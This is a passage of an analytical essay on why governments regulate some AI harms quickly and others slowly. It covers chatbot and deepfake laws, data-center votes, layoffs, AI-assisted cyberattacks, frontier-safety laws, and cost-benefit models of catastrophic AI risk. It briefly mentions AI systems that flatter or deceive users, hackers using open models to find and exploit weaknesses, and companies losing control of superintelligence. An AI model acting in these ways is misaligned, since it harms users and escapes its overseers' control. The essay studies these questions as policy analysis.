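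Other states soon followed California. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 chatbot laws that 15 states had enacted by August 2026. Fourteen of the 16 require a chatbot to disclose that it is not human, which costs almost nothing. The issue doesn't divide the parties much. Democrats introduced 53% of the chatbot bills and Republicans 46%, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). By August, the U.S. House had passed one bill that covers chatbots and Senate committees had approved two others, but none had become law.

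Newer laws require more. In September 2026 Newsom signed one that legislators named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents sued OpenAI in August of that year. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors can talk to a chatbot and requires companies to alert parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could face legal liability. The law also requires companies to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit. OpenAI supported it.

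A New York law signed in October goes further in some ways. It bans a dozen kinds of chatbot behavior with minors, such as flattery, encouraging secrecy and claiming to have emotions. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) says penalties could include shutting the chatbot down. The law takes effect in January 2027. Gluck warned that some of its categories are so broad that ordinary conversation may be hard to tell from prohibited behavior. Eight states also sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults.

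AI also makes it easy to turn an ordinary photo into a deepfake nude. In the fall of 2023, boys at high schools in Texas and New Jersey did this to girls they knew, and some of the girls campaigned for a law. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act about a year and a half later, in May 2025. It makes it a federal crime to publish real or fake intimate images without consent, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Websites had until May 2026 to set up a removal process. The House passed the act 409 to 2. It mainly burdens websites and people who want to publish such images, and hardly anyone in Congress was willing to defend the latter.

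However, journalists had reported on pornographic deepfakes of actresses as early as December 2017, more than seven years before the law. Those victims were identifiable too. By 2023 the tools were so easy to use that any parent could imagine a daughter among the victims, which fits the overlap explanation. But ChatGPT had also made Congress more interested in AI in general. States have continued to add their own rules, and Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) lists deepfake penalties among the subjects of recent laws.

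Schools can act even faster. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, about five weeks after its release, and lifted the ban that May. In September 2026, the city announced a new ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). California's laws from that month also let families opt out of school laptops, as Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) reports.

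The students who are supposed to learn more without AI are almost exactly the people who have to give it up, but they have no vote on the school board. The first ban was short-lived partly because officials decided that students were losing something useful. A rule can therefore come quickly but fail to last when the people it is meant to help also bear its burden.

### Data centers

Data centers use a lot of electricity and water, and many have noisy cooling equipment and diesel backup generators. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a count by Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections. By the day after the November 2026 midterms, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers that year and favored tighter control in 46. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) partly attributes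 these results to anger over utility costs and pollution.

Such measures are most likely to reach the ballot where people already object, so these votes were not a random sample, but the margin is still striking. Councils have also acted. Six days after the midterms, the council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5 to 0 to extend its moratorium until June 2027.

The people who decide here are the people who live with the noise and fumes, but they aren't the main payers. When a county refuses a data center, most of the cost falls on the company and on people elsewhere who use AI. The rule that a restraint serves the payers when sB > C therefore needs a small change. If voters receive a share s of the benefit and bear a share v of the cost, they gain when

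sB > vC.

Suppose a moratorium spares a county $20 million worth of noise, pollution and strain on its water supply. It costs $100 million in all, but only $10 million of that is lost wages and taxes in the county. The residents gain a net $10 million, while society as a whole loses $80 million. The moratorium is politically easy for officials because outsiders bear most of its cost, just as outsiders bore the pollution that officials allowed in the border studies.

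Residents might change their minds if the outsiders paid them. Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that President Trump tried this with a "data center dividend", but it appears to have backfired. Residents may have thought the payment too small for what they would have to put up with, or they may not have trusted the offer.

In Memphis, local control took longer and achieved less. Elon Musk's company xAI began building a huge data center there in 2024. In October 2026 the city council split 6 to 6 over an 18-month moratorium, with one member absent, and settled for a 135-day pause (DemCast USA, Canter and Carter, 2026, *Data Centers Are on Your Ballot. Memphis Lost by One Vote*). A gas plant powering xAI's second data center in the area is across the state line in Mississippi, where the council has no authority. The NAACP, a civil rights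 group, is suing over the plant under the Clean Air Act, and in October a federal judge refused to dismiss the case.

A local moratorium also leaves some of the harm in place. Utilities often spread the cost of new power lines and plants over all their customers, so residents of a town that turns away a data center may still pay for one in the next county. The company can usually build elsewhere, so moratoriums affect where AI companies put their computers more than how much AI they develop.

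### Jobs

Job loss is the clearest counterexample to the overlap explanation, because the victims are adults who can vote and who know what they have lost. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 in which a company named AI as the reason, or about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, points out that the count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled when people leave. In June, Goldman used a model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects.

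The rules that followed are few and mild. Since 2025, New York has asked employers to state on mass layoff notices whether automation played a part. Illinois passed a law in 2024 against AI that discriminates in hiring and firing. Neither measure stops an employer from replacing staff with software. Legislators have proposed more, and the law firm Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers five leading states, includes job displacement as a subject.

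Cost probably explains much of this. Suppose a company saves $50,000 a year by replacing an employee who earns $60,000 with software that costs $10,000 a year. Goldman found that displaced workers in jobs exposed to AI take about five weeks longer to find new work, which would cost this employee about $5,800 in pay. Even if the employee needs six months in all to find a similar job, the loss is $30,000 and happens only once. A rule that saved the job would cost the company and its customers more than the employee would gain, and hardly any of the benefit would go to those paying for it.

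This calculation assumes that the employee eventually earns as much as before, which often isn't true. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and older are hit hardest. If the new job pays $10,000 a year less for ten years, the loss grows to $130,000, but the company saves $500,000 over those years. Governments usually respond to such losses with unemployment benefits, which help the worker without stopping the company from using the technology.

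It is also hard to prove that a particular job was lost to AI. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or cut staff to pay for AI equipment that doesn't do the work those staff did. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts announced layoffs, said that whether or not AI is replacing the jobs, the money for them is going to AI. Doctors had similar trouble tracing the lead in a child's blood to cars.

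Political pressure may also have eased. By Challenger's count, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. Goldman estimates that data centers have raised construction employment 319,000 above its normal trend, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

Most of the job losses may still lie ahead. Goldman's Joseph Briggs forecasts that AI could displace one in 11 workers and that many employers will wait for a recession to make the cuts (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). That would harm far more workers at once, but a government in a recession may also be less willing to make companies pay to keep them.

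### Cyberattacks

AI-assisted cyberattacks also have domestic victims, but the attackers and the AI models they use are often abroad. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, said on November 24, 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that attackers combine cheap open models, which anybody can download, with software that security experts built to test defenses. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the hacker gave the AI only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a weakness.

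The increase may have surprised officials. In June the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that when the British agency published its annual report on November 3, experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the number of weaknesses AI was uncovering. The agency described such a rise three weeks later.

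The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with advice rather than new rules. It said that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. Martin (2026) adds in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses were new. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" and calls for urgent investment.

This leaves the potential victims to pay for their own protection, so overlap should be high. A company that updates its software gets much of the benefit, but not all of it. A break-in at a hospital, for example, also hurts the patients whose records the hackers steal. Organizations have therefore underinvested for years, even though they could have protected themselves without any agreement with others.

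Limiting the AI models would be much harder. Hacking is already illegal, so a new law would have to restrict the companies that make the models or everyone who uses them. Some attackers rely on older Chinese models that are already public, and no British or American law can recall them. Attacks began rising only a few months ago, so the lack of new law is weak evidence of how quickly governments regulate.

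### Laws before there are victims

California's SB 53 is a problem for the overlap explanation in the opposite way, because it covers harm that has not yet happened. It applies to frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes the law's aim as preventing "catastrophic risk", which includes serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, two weeks before he signed the law on companion chatbots.

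He had vetoed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the two.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

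For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation. SB 53 allows up to $1 million. It mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it does not require them to delay a release.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became milder in a similar way. Legislators passed it in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul thought it imposed broad duties without enough detail. She signed it that December on the condition that they amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must register with the state by January 1, 2027, when the act takes effect. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates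 AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general set up a team in November to enforce it.

Illinois enacted the third such law, SB 315, in mid-2026. It adds a yearly independent audit for large developers (KPMG, *State AI Safety Laws*, 2026) and bars Illinois cities from regulating frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws' shared template as, in effect, a national standard. Once developers had written safety plans for California, the other states could ask for much the same at little extra cost. Bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models have not become law.

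### Were the quick laws the cheap ones?

The table shows how long it took to get a binding rule after each harm first received wide attention.

| Harm | Wide attention | Binding rule | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots and children | October 2024 | SB 243, October 2025 | 1 year |
| Intimate deepfakes | Fall 2023 | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | 1½ years |
| Data centers in Memphis | Mid-2024 | 135-day pause, October 2026 | More than 2 years |
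| Catastrophic risk | May 2023 | SB 53, September 2025 | 2⅓ years |
| Layoffs attributed to AI | May 2023 | No limit on replacing workers | 3½ years so far |

The two quickest laws protect identifiable victims, mostly young people, as the overlap explanation predicts. But the risk with no victims got a law while laid-off workers did not, and Memphis took about as long to pause data centers as California did to pass SB 53. The dates are also open to dispute. Counting from 2017 would move deepfakes to the bottom of the table.

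The cost of a rule fits the record better than how close its victims live. Chatbot notices, the removal of illegal images and published safety plans are cheap compared with keeping workers whom software could replace. Newsom's decisions are the best evidence, because he considered pairs of bills that had the same victims but different costs. He signed the cheaper of two bills on children and chatbots and vetoed the more expensive one. On catastrophic risk, he vetoed an expensive bill and signed a cheaper one a year later. The bills differed in other ways, and Newsom gave reasons besides cost, but neither of the tougher bills failed because its victims lived farther away.

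Victims may still affect how much cost politicians are willing to impose. After Adam Raine's death became widely known, California adopted audits and potential liability for chatbot companies, which go well beyond the notices in SB 243. But Illinois also added audits to its law on catastrophic risk, without victims to cite. In both areas, states started with modest duties and made them stricter once companies had shown they could comply.

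OpenAI's support for the California law may have a similar explanation. It had introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a year before Newsom signed the law, so it had already paid for some of what the state now requires. American CFC makers had a similar reason to favor international limits in the 1980s.

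## Catastrophic AI risk: what restraint is worth to people alive today

States passed laws on catastrophic AI risk before anyone had been hurt. If an AI catastrophe came within a few decades, it would mostly kill people who are already alive, including those who would have to pay to prevent it. Most of the projected harm from ozone loss and carbon dioxide was to later generations, and AI risk can look similar because it has had no victims yet.

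Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and lose control of it. Others fear that people will use AI to design something like a deadlier smallpox. Nobody can work out the probability from past cases, so estimates rely on judgment. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording.

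Shulman and Thornley calculate in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that if the United States prevented a global catastrophe in 2035, about 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people who were alive in 2025. In the EPA's ozone projection, people already alive made up 1.7% of the deaths.

The overlap shrinks if the danger is further off. Suppose, as in the climate calculation, that the population stays constant and people now alive die off evenly over 80 years. They would make up 88% of the victims of a catastrophe in ten years and half of the victims in forty. These shares leave out everyone who would never be born. Counting them makes the total loss far larger but doesn't change what people alive today stand to lose.

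### What the living would give up

Restraint could mean releasing new models more slowly, limiting the computing power that companies use to train them, or banning some kinds of AI altogether. People would lose some of the benefits that AI might otherwise bring them.

One loss is income. Jones considers scenarios in which AI raises economic growth from 2% a year to 10%. After ten years at the higher rate, a household that earns $60,000 today would earn about $156,000 instead of $73,000. Savers would also lose returns on shares in AI companies, but the models below either omit these returns or include them in lost income.

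The other loss is medical. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to bring cures for all diseases and treatments that reverse aging. A short delay would only postpone these gains for most people, but anyone who died in the meantime would miss them.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction is worth taking for faster growth. The answer depends heavily on how much people gain from extra money once they are rich. Economists model this with a utility function, which assigns a score to each level of consumption. A number, γ, sets how quickly the score flattens out as consumption rises. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the score, without limit, but if γ is 2 or more, the score has a ceiling.

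Jones starts from the usual value of a statistical life, about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that makes a year of life worth $250,000, or about six times what an average American consumes in a year. In the simpler of two models, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Another year is worth the risk as long as

δ × v < g,

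where v is the value of a year of life, as a multiple of yearly consumption. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, the left side starts at 6%, so society should use the AI. As people get richer, v rises, because extra money is worth less to them and they have more to lose by dying. They should stop when v reaches 10.

If γ is 1, v takes 40 years to reach 10. By then consumption has grown 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, v reaches 10 in four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, the left side starts at 12% and society should not use the AI at all. Jones made up both values of δ to illustrate the trade-off.

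The second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people first use the AI. In this model, AI may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited income | Unlimited income and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
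| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, a year of life at today's average American income scores 6, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. Ordinary growth would also bring people close to 7 eventually, so even unlimited income justifies only a small risk of extinction. This limit doesn't apply to the value of extra years of life. If γ were 1, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for unlimited income. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that a large economic literature focuses on values of γ above 1.

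In the two lower rows, the researchers' median risk of 5% to 10% is too high to accept for 10% growth alone, but not for 10% growth with a doubled lifespan. Whether people should want restraint for their own sake therefore depends largely on what they expect AI to do for medicine.

Jones's calculation includes people born later, but the table also holds if only people alive today are counted. The result depends only on the discount rate minus the birth rate, and Jones sets that difference at 1%. Ignoring future births and discounting at 1% therefore gives the same numbers.

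People with different incomes should also disagree about how much risk to accept. With γ at 2 and no change in lifespan, an average American should accept a 4.9% risk in return for 10% growth. By the same formula, someone who consumes half as much should accept 10%, and someone who consumes twice as much should accept only 2.4%.

### How much to spend on safety

In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Jones compares the problem with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

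Jones's main case uses these assumptions:

- Without spending on safety, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone within about ten years.
- Half of that risk will remain however much people spend.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest.
- People put no value on future generations.

Jones finds that it would then be best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years to reduce the risk. When Jones varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1%. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Including one future generation as large as the present population raises the main result from 15.8% to 29.5%.

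The 15.8% figure looks too high for these assumptions. The model uses consumption, about $56,000 a person a year, as income. Spending 15.8% of that for ten years would cost each person about $88,000 and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 draft appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost.

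When both sides of Jones's equation cover ten years, the best amount to spend against a 1% risk is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk is above roughly 2.4%, and at 5% the best amount is about 8% of income a year. The average from the simulations must be too high for the same reason. People who accept the researchers' median estimate would still have a selfish reason to spend heavily, but those who put the risk at 1% would need a cheaper way to reduce it.

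### An ordinary cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley think there are cheaper ways. They apply the US government's usual method to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points in that time.

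With a world population below 9 billion, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe would be at least 5/9. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. A cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Among 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, they are worth $646 billion.
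5. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today.

Living Americans would therefore gain $117 billion more than the package costs, even with the lowest official value of a statistical life and the highest official discount rate. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. Assuming that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the total benefit is over 20 times the cost.

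The weak point in Shulman and Thornley's argument is the reduction in risk, which is their own judgment. In Jones's main case, a whole year's GDP lowers the risk by only 0.25 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction of 0.1 points for a small fraction of that money, which makes each dollar more than ten times as effective. Cheap measures that nobody has tried may well achieve more per dollar than a huge program does on average, but neither assumption can be checked against a track record.

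Most of the $400 billion would go to preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley set aside up to $10 billion for AI safety research and governance. By their method, that spending would pay for itself, counting only the benefits to Americans now alive, if it lowered the risk by 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 50,000.

Slowing AI down would probably cost far more than research. Suppose a slowdown lowers everyone's income by 1% for ten years. With GDP at $85,000 a person, that costs each American $8,500, or $2.8 trillion in total. If we value a life at $10 million, people would gain if the slowdown lowered their own risk of death by more than 0.085 percentage points. That is about a sixtieth of a 5% risk, or a twelfth of a 1% risk.

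This threshold is low if the slowdown only reduces income, but much higher if it also delays cures for people who are dying now.

### The cost of waiting

Bostrom wrote partly in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI and call their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom points out that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

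The simplest version of the argument compares life expectancies. Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, people can expect to live longer by launching as long as

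(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97%. The same formula gives different limits for people of different ages, and for a more modest medical advance that adds only 20 years.

| Years left without superintelligence | Limit if it adds 20 years | Limit if it raises life expectancy to 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 99% |
| 40 | 33% | 97% |
| 60 | 25% | 96% |

Older people have fewer years to lose, so they can accept more risk. The very high limits in the last column depend on treating a small chance of an enormously long life as equal to the near certainty of an ordinary one, a bet few people would accept. They also depend on people not discounting their own future. With a 3% yearly discount rate and a constant yearly risk of death, the limit for someone with 40 years left drops from 97% to 44%.

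The choice so far has been between launching now and never launching. Bostrom's more useful models allow people to wait while researchers make the AI safer. Suppose their work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The table shows a person's chance of surviving to see a successful launch, for different risks of dying during the year of waiting.

| Risk from launching now | Launch now | Wait a year, 0.1% risk of dying | Wait a year, 1% risk of dying | Wait a year, 5% risk of dying |
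|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.0% | 81.9% | 81.2% | 77.9% |
| 5% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 94.5% | 90.7% |

A healthy young adult should want to wait in both cases, and a frail 85-year-old in neither. The 170,000 daily deaths come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. For a person with that average yearly risk of death, waiting is clearly better if the launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and worse if the chance is 5%. At 10%, the two options are almost equal. These comparisons assume that the launch leads to much longer lives. If it doesn't, someone who dies during the wait loses much less.

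The best launch date also depends on how fast safety improves. Bostrom finds that people should launch early if progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and also if it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The longest delays are best when progress is in between. Most of the best delays Bostrom calculates are under ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. Discounting usually lengthens the best delay, and a better quality of life after the launch shortens it. Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, it is best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

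Other work on timing also allows for a pause. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Tom Houlden extended Jones's growth model to include a pause. An error in the code hid some cases in which pausing was the best choice, until it was corrected in August 2025.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist. In the online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. Even people now alive care about more than their own survival. One reader on the forum LessWrong objected that they also care about their children and about the world continuing after them. A grandmother of 85 might prefer to wait even though she would probably not live to benefit.

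Age also doesn't reliably predict what people think. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's position abhorrent. He is 58 and has fewer years left than most people, so by the simple formula he has more reason to take the gamble. But he worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he turns 65.

Bostrom's argument is a serious problem for the idea that overlap between those who bear the harm and those who pay to prevent it leads to restraint. A smelter's neighbors gain little from its smoke, but the potential victims of superintelligence would also receive its benefits, and they have only a few decades to do so. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that actors who care only about their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Later generations would bear part of the loss from a failed launch but would lose little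 if the present generation spent an extra 20 years making it safer.

### If the risk is close to zero

For people who think an AI catastrophe is practically impossible, restraint does some harm and almost no good. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 and a life is valued at $10 million, removing the risk entirely is worth $1,000 to each American. The slowdown described above would cost $8,500 and could also delay medical advances. The economist Joshua Gans titled a post about Jones's spending paper *I think we will be ok*.

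But a slowdown can be worth its cost even to someone who thinks the risk is probably zero. Suppose they are 90% sure that AI can't cause a catastrophe, but think the risk is 5% if they are wrong. Their overall estimate is then 0.5%. A slowdown that removed a fifth of this risk would be worth $10,000 to them, more than the $8,500 it cost. To conclude that it wasn't worth the cost, they would have to be more confident that AI can't cause a catastrophe, doubt that a slowdown would remove that much of the risk, or expect a large medical loss from it.

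*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, estimates that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid a risk of about 1%. They chose that risk to represent the low estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The sacrifice in their model is far larger than Jones's formula supports when both sides cover ten years, partly because they assume the money would remove the risk completely. They also assume that AI would otherwise raise growth to 30% a year, so people have much more to lose. Someone who expects AI to be an ordinary technology would reject that growth rate as well as the high estimates of danger.

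### Whether people think the harm would be theirs

Most Americans say they are worried about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys with random samples, and in all five more people viewed AI negatively than positively. In a separate Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

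In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults that month, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

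These answers don't show that people expect the harm to reach them. Someone who thinks AI might threaten humanity in 2150 could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned. Roser takes the result to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists, but the poll didn't ask how likely they thought it was. None of the published results show what people would give up to reduce it. On climate change, many people said they would pay 1% of their income, but Americans would add only a few dollars a month to their electricity bills.

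People find it easier to picture a personal loss when they talk about work. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), worries most about AI taking jobs, including his own. He can picture a constant stream of self-driving trucks on the highway.

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The two concerns clearly coexist, and there is little sign in the results that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms, as some critics worry. However, a single poll can't show whether concern about jobs would have been even higher without that talk.

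Public opinion also hasn't closely tracked talk of AI's dangers in recent years. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Since then it has stayed between 50% and 52%, and the share more excited than concerned has stayed close to 10%, although AI has become far more capable.

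Wealth may affect how people see the risk. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to fear more for the future. Jones's model could explain this, since it predicts that richer people will accept less risk because they have more to lose and gain less from extra income. But people in those countries may also have seen more of AI's faults, or more news about its dangers. To tell these explanations apart, pollsters would have to ask people how likely they think AI is to kill them, and how many years of slower progress they would accept to reduce that risk.

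## Catastrophic AI risk: companies and countries that decide for others

Most people who would die in an AI catastrophe have no say in how companies develop AI. A few firms, most of them American, decide how quickly to build more capable models and how thoroughly to test them. Unlike a factory owner who lives upwind of the smoke, the staff and owners of an AI company would not escape human extinction. But they would be a tiny fraction of the victims, and they keep much of the profit.

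### What a developer gains by holding back

Suppose 10,000 people own and run a company that develops frontier AI, or one in 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people. If the company delays a model and thereby lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the delay is worth $10,000 to each person at the American value of $10 million a life. The total benefit B is $80 trillion, of which the company's own people receive sB = $100 million. If the delay costs them C = $1 billion in profit, they lose $900 million on balance, although the world gains 80,000 times the cost. The American value of a life is too high for most countries, but even a tenth of the total benefit would be 8,000 times the cost.

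The richest of these people should be willing to pay far more for their own safety. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that the seven cofounders of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, hold about $99 billion in stock, or $14 billion each. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, though they can revoke the pledge. By Jones's formula, someone who consumes 1,000 times as much as the average American should give up 12% of it to avoid a 1% risk of death if γ is 1. If γ is 2, they should give up almost 99%, because the extra consumption hardly improves their life.

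A founder who takes the risk seriously therefore has a strong selfish reason for caution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Greed is a poor explanation for why he keeps building it, since at those odds he should gladly trade most of his fortune for a safer world. But he may not be able to make that trade. If a rival would release a similar model a few months later, a company that holds back loses its lead and barely lowers the risk.

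### A race that makes every team less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level q between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability q and causes a disaster with probability 1 − q.

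A team scores 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included, and all have chosen the same q. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth qe more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains εqe/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the extra risk costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, at

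q = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, they take full precautions. The table shows the risk of disaster when μ is 1.

| Enmity | 2 teams, skills unknown | 2 teams, skills known to all | 5 teams, skills unknown | 5 teams, skills known to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% | 60% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 19% | 0% | 39% |

The risk of an AI catastrophe is higher when competing teams know one another's skills, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead. Openness could still be worthwhile in practice, since companies that hide their progress are harder to hold to an agreement.

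Every team in this model gets the worst possible score in a disaster, yet they still run the risk. Making developers suffer more of the harm would therefore not be enough to stop them, but an agreement to take full precautions would be. For two teams with an enmity of 1 each, it would raise each team's expected score from 0.25 to 0.5. For five teams, the score would rise from 0.04 to 0.2.

The result depends heavily on enmity. Few executives would see a rival's success as no better than their own death, and a founder who comes second may still be a billionaire. At a lower and more plausible enmity, much of the danger disappears if there are few teams. The model also assumes that safety only slows a team down, but Amodei disagrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies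 become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which makes its rivals race too.

### Making developers pay for the harm

If a company had to compensate everyone it hurt, it would bear the whole cost of the harm, as if it had harmed only itself. Tort law, under which people who suffer harm can sue for damages, does this for ordinary accidents. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that it should do the same for AI. He wants lawsuits to be the main part of AI governance, rather than mostly a way to fill gaps until government agencies regulate AI.

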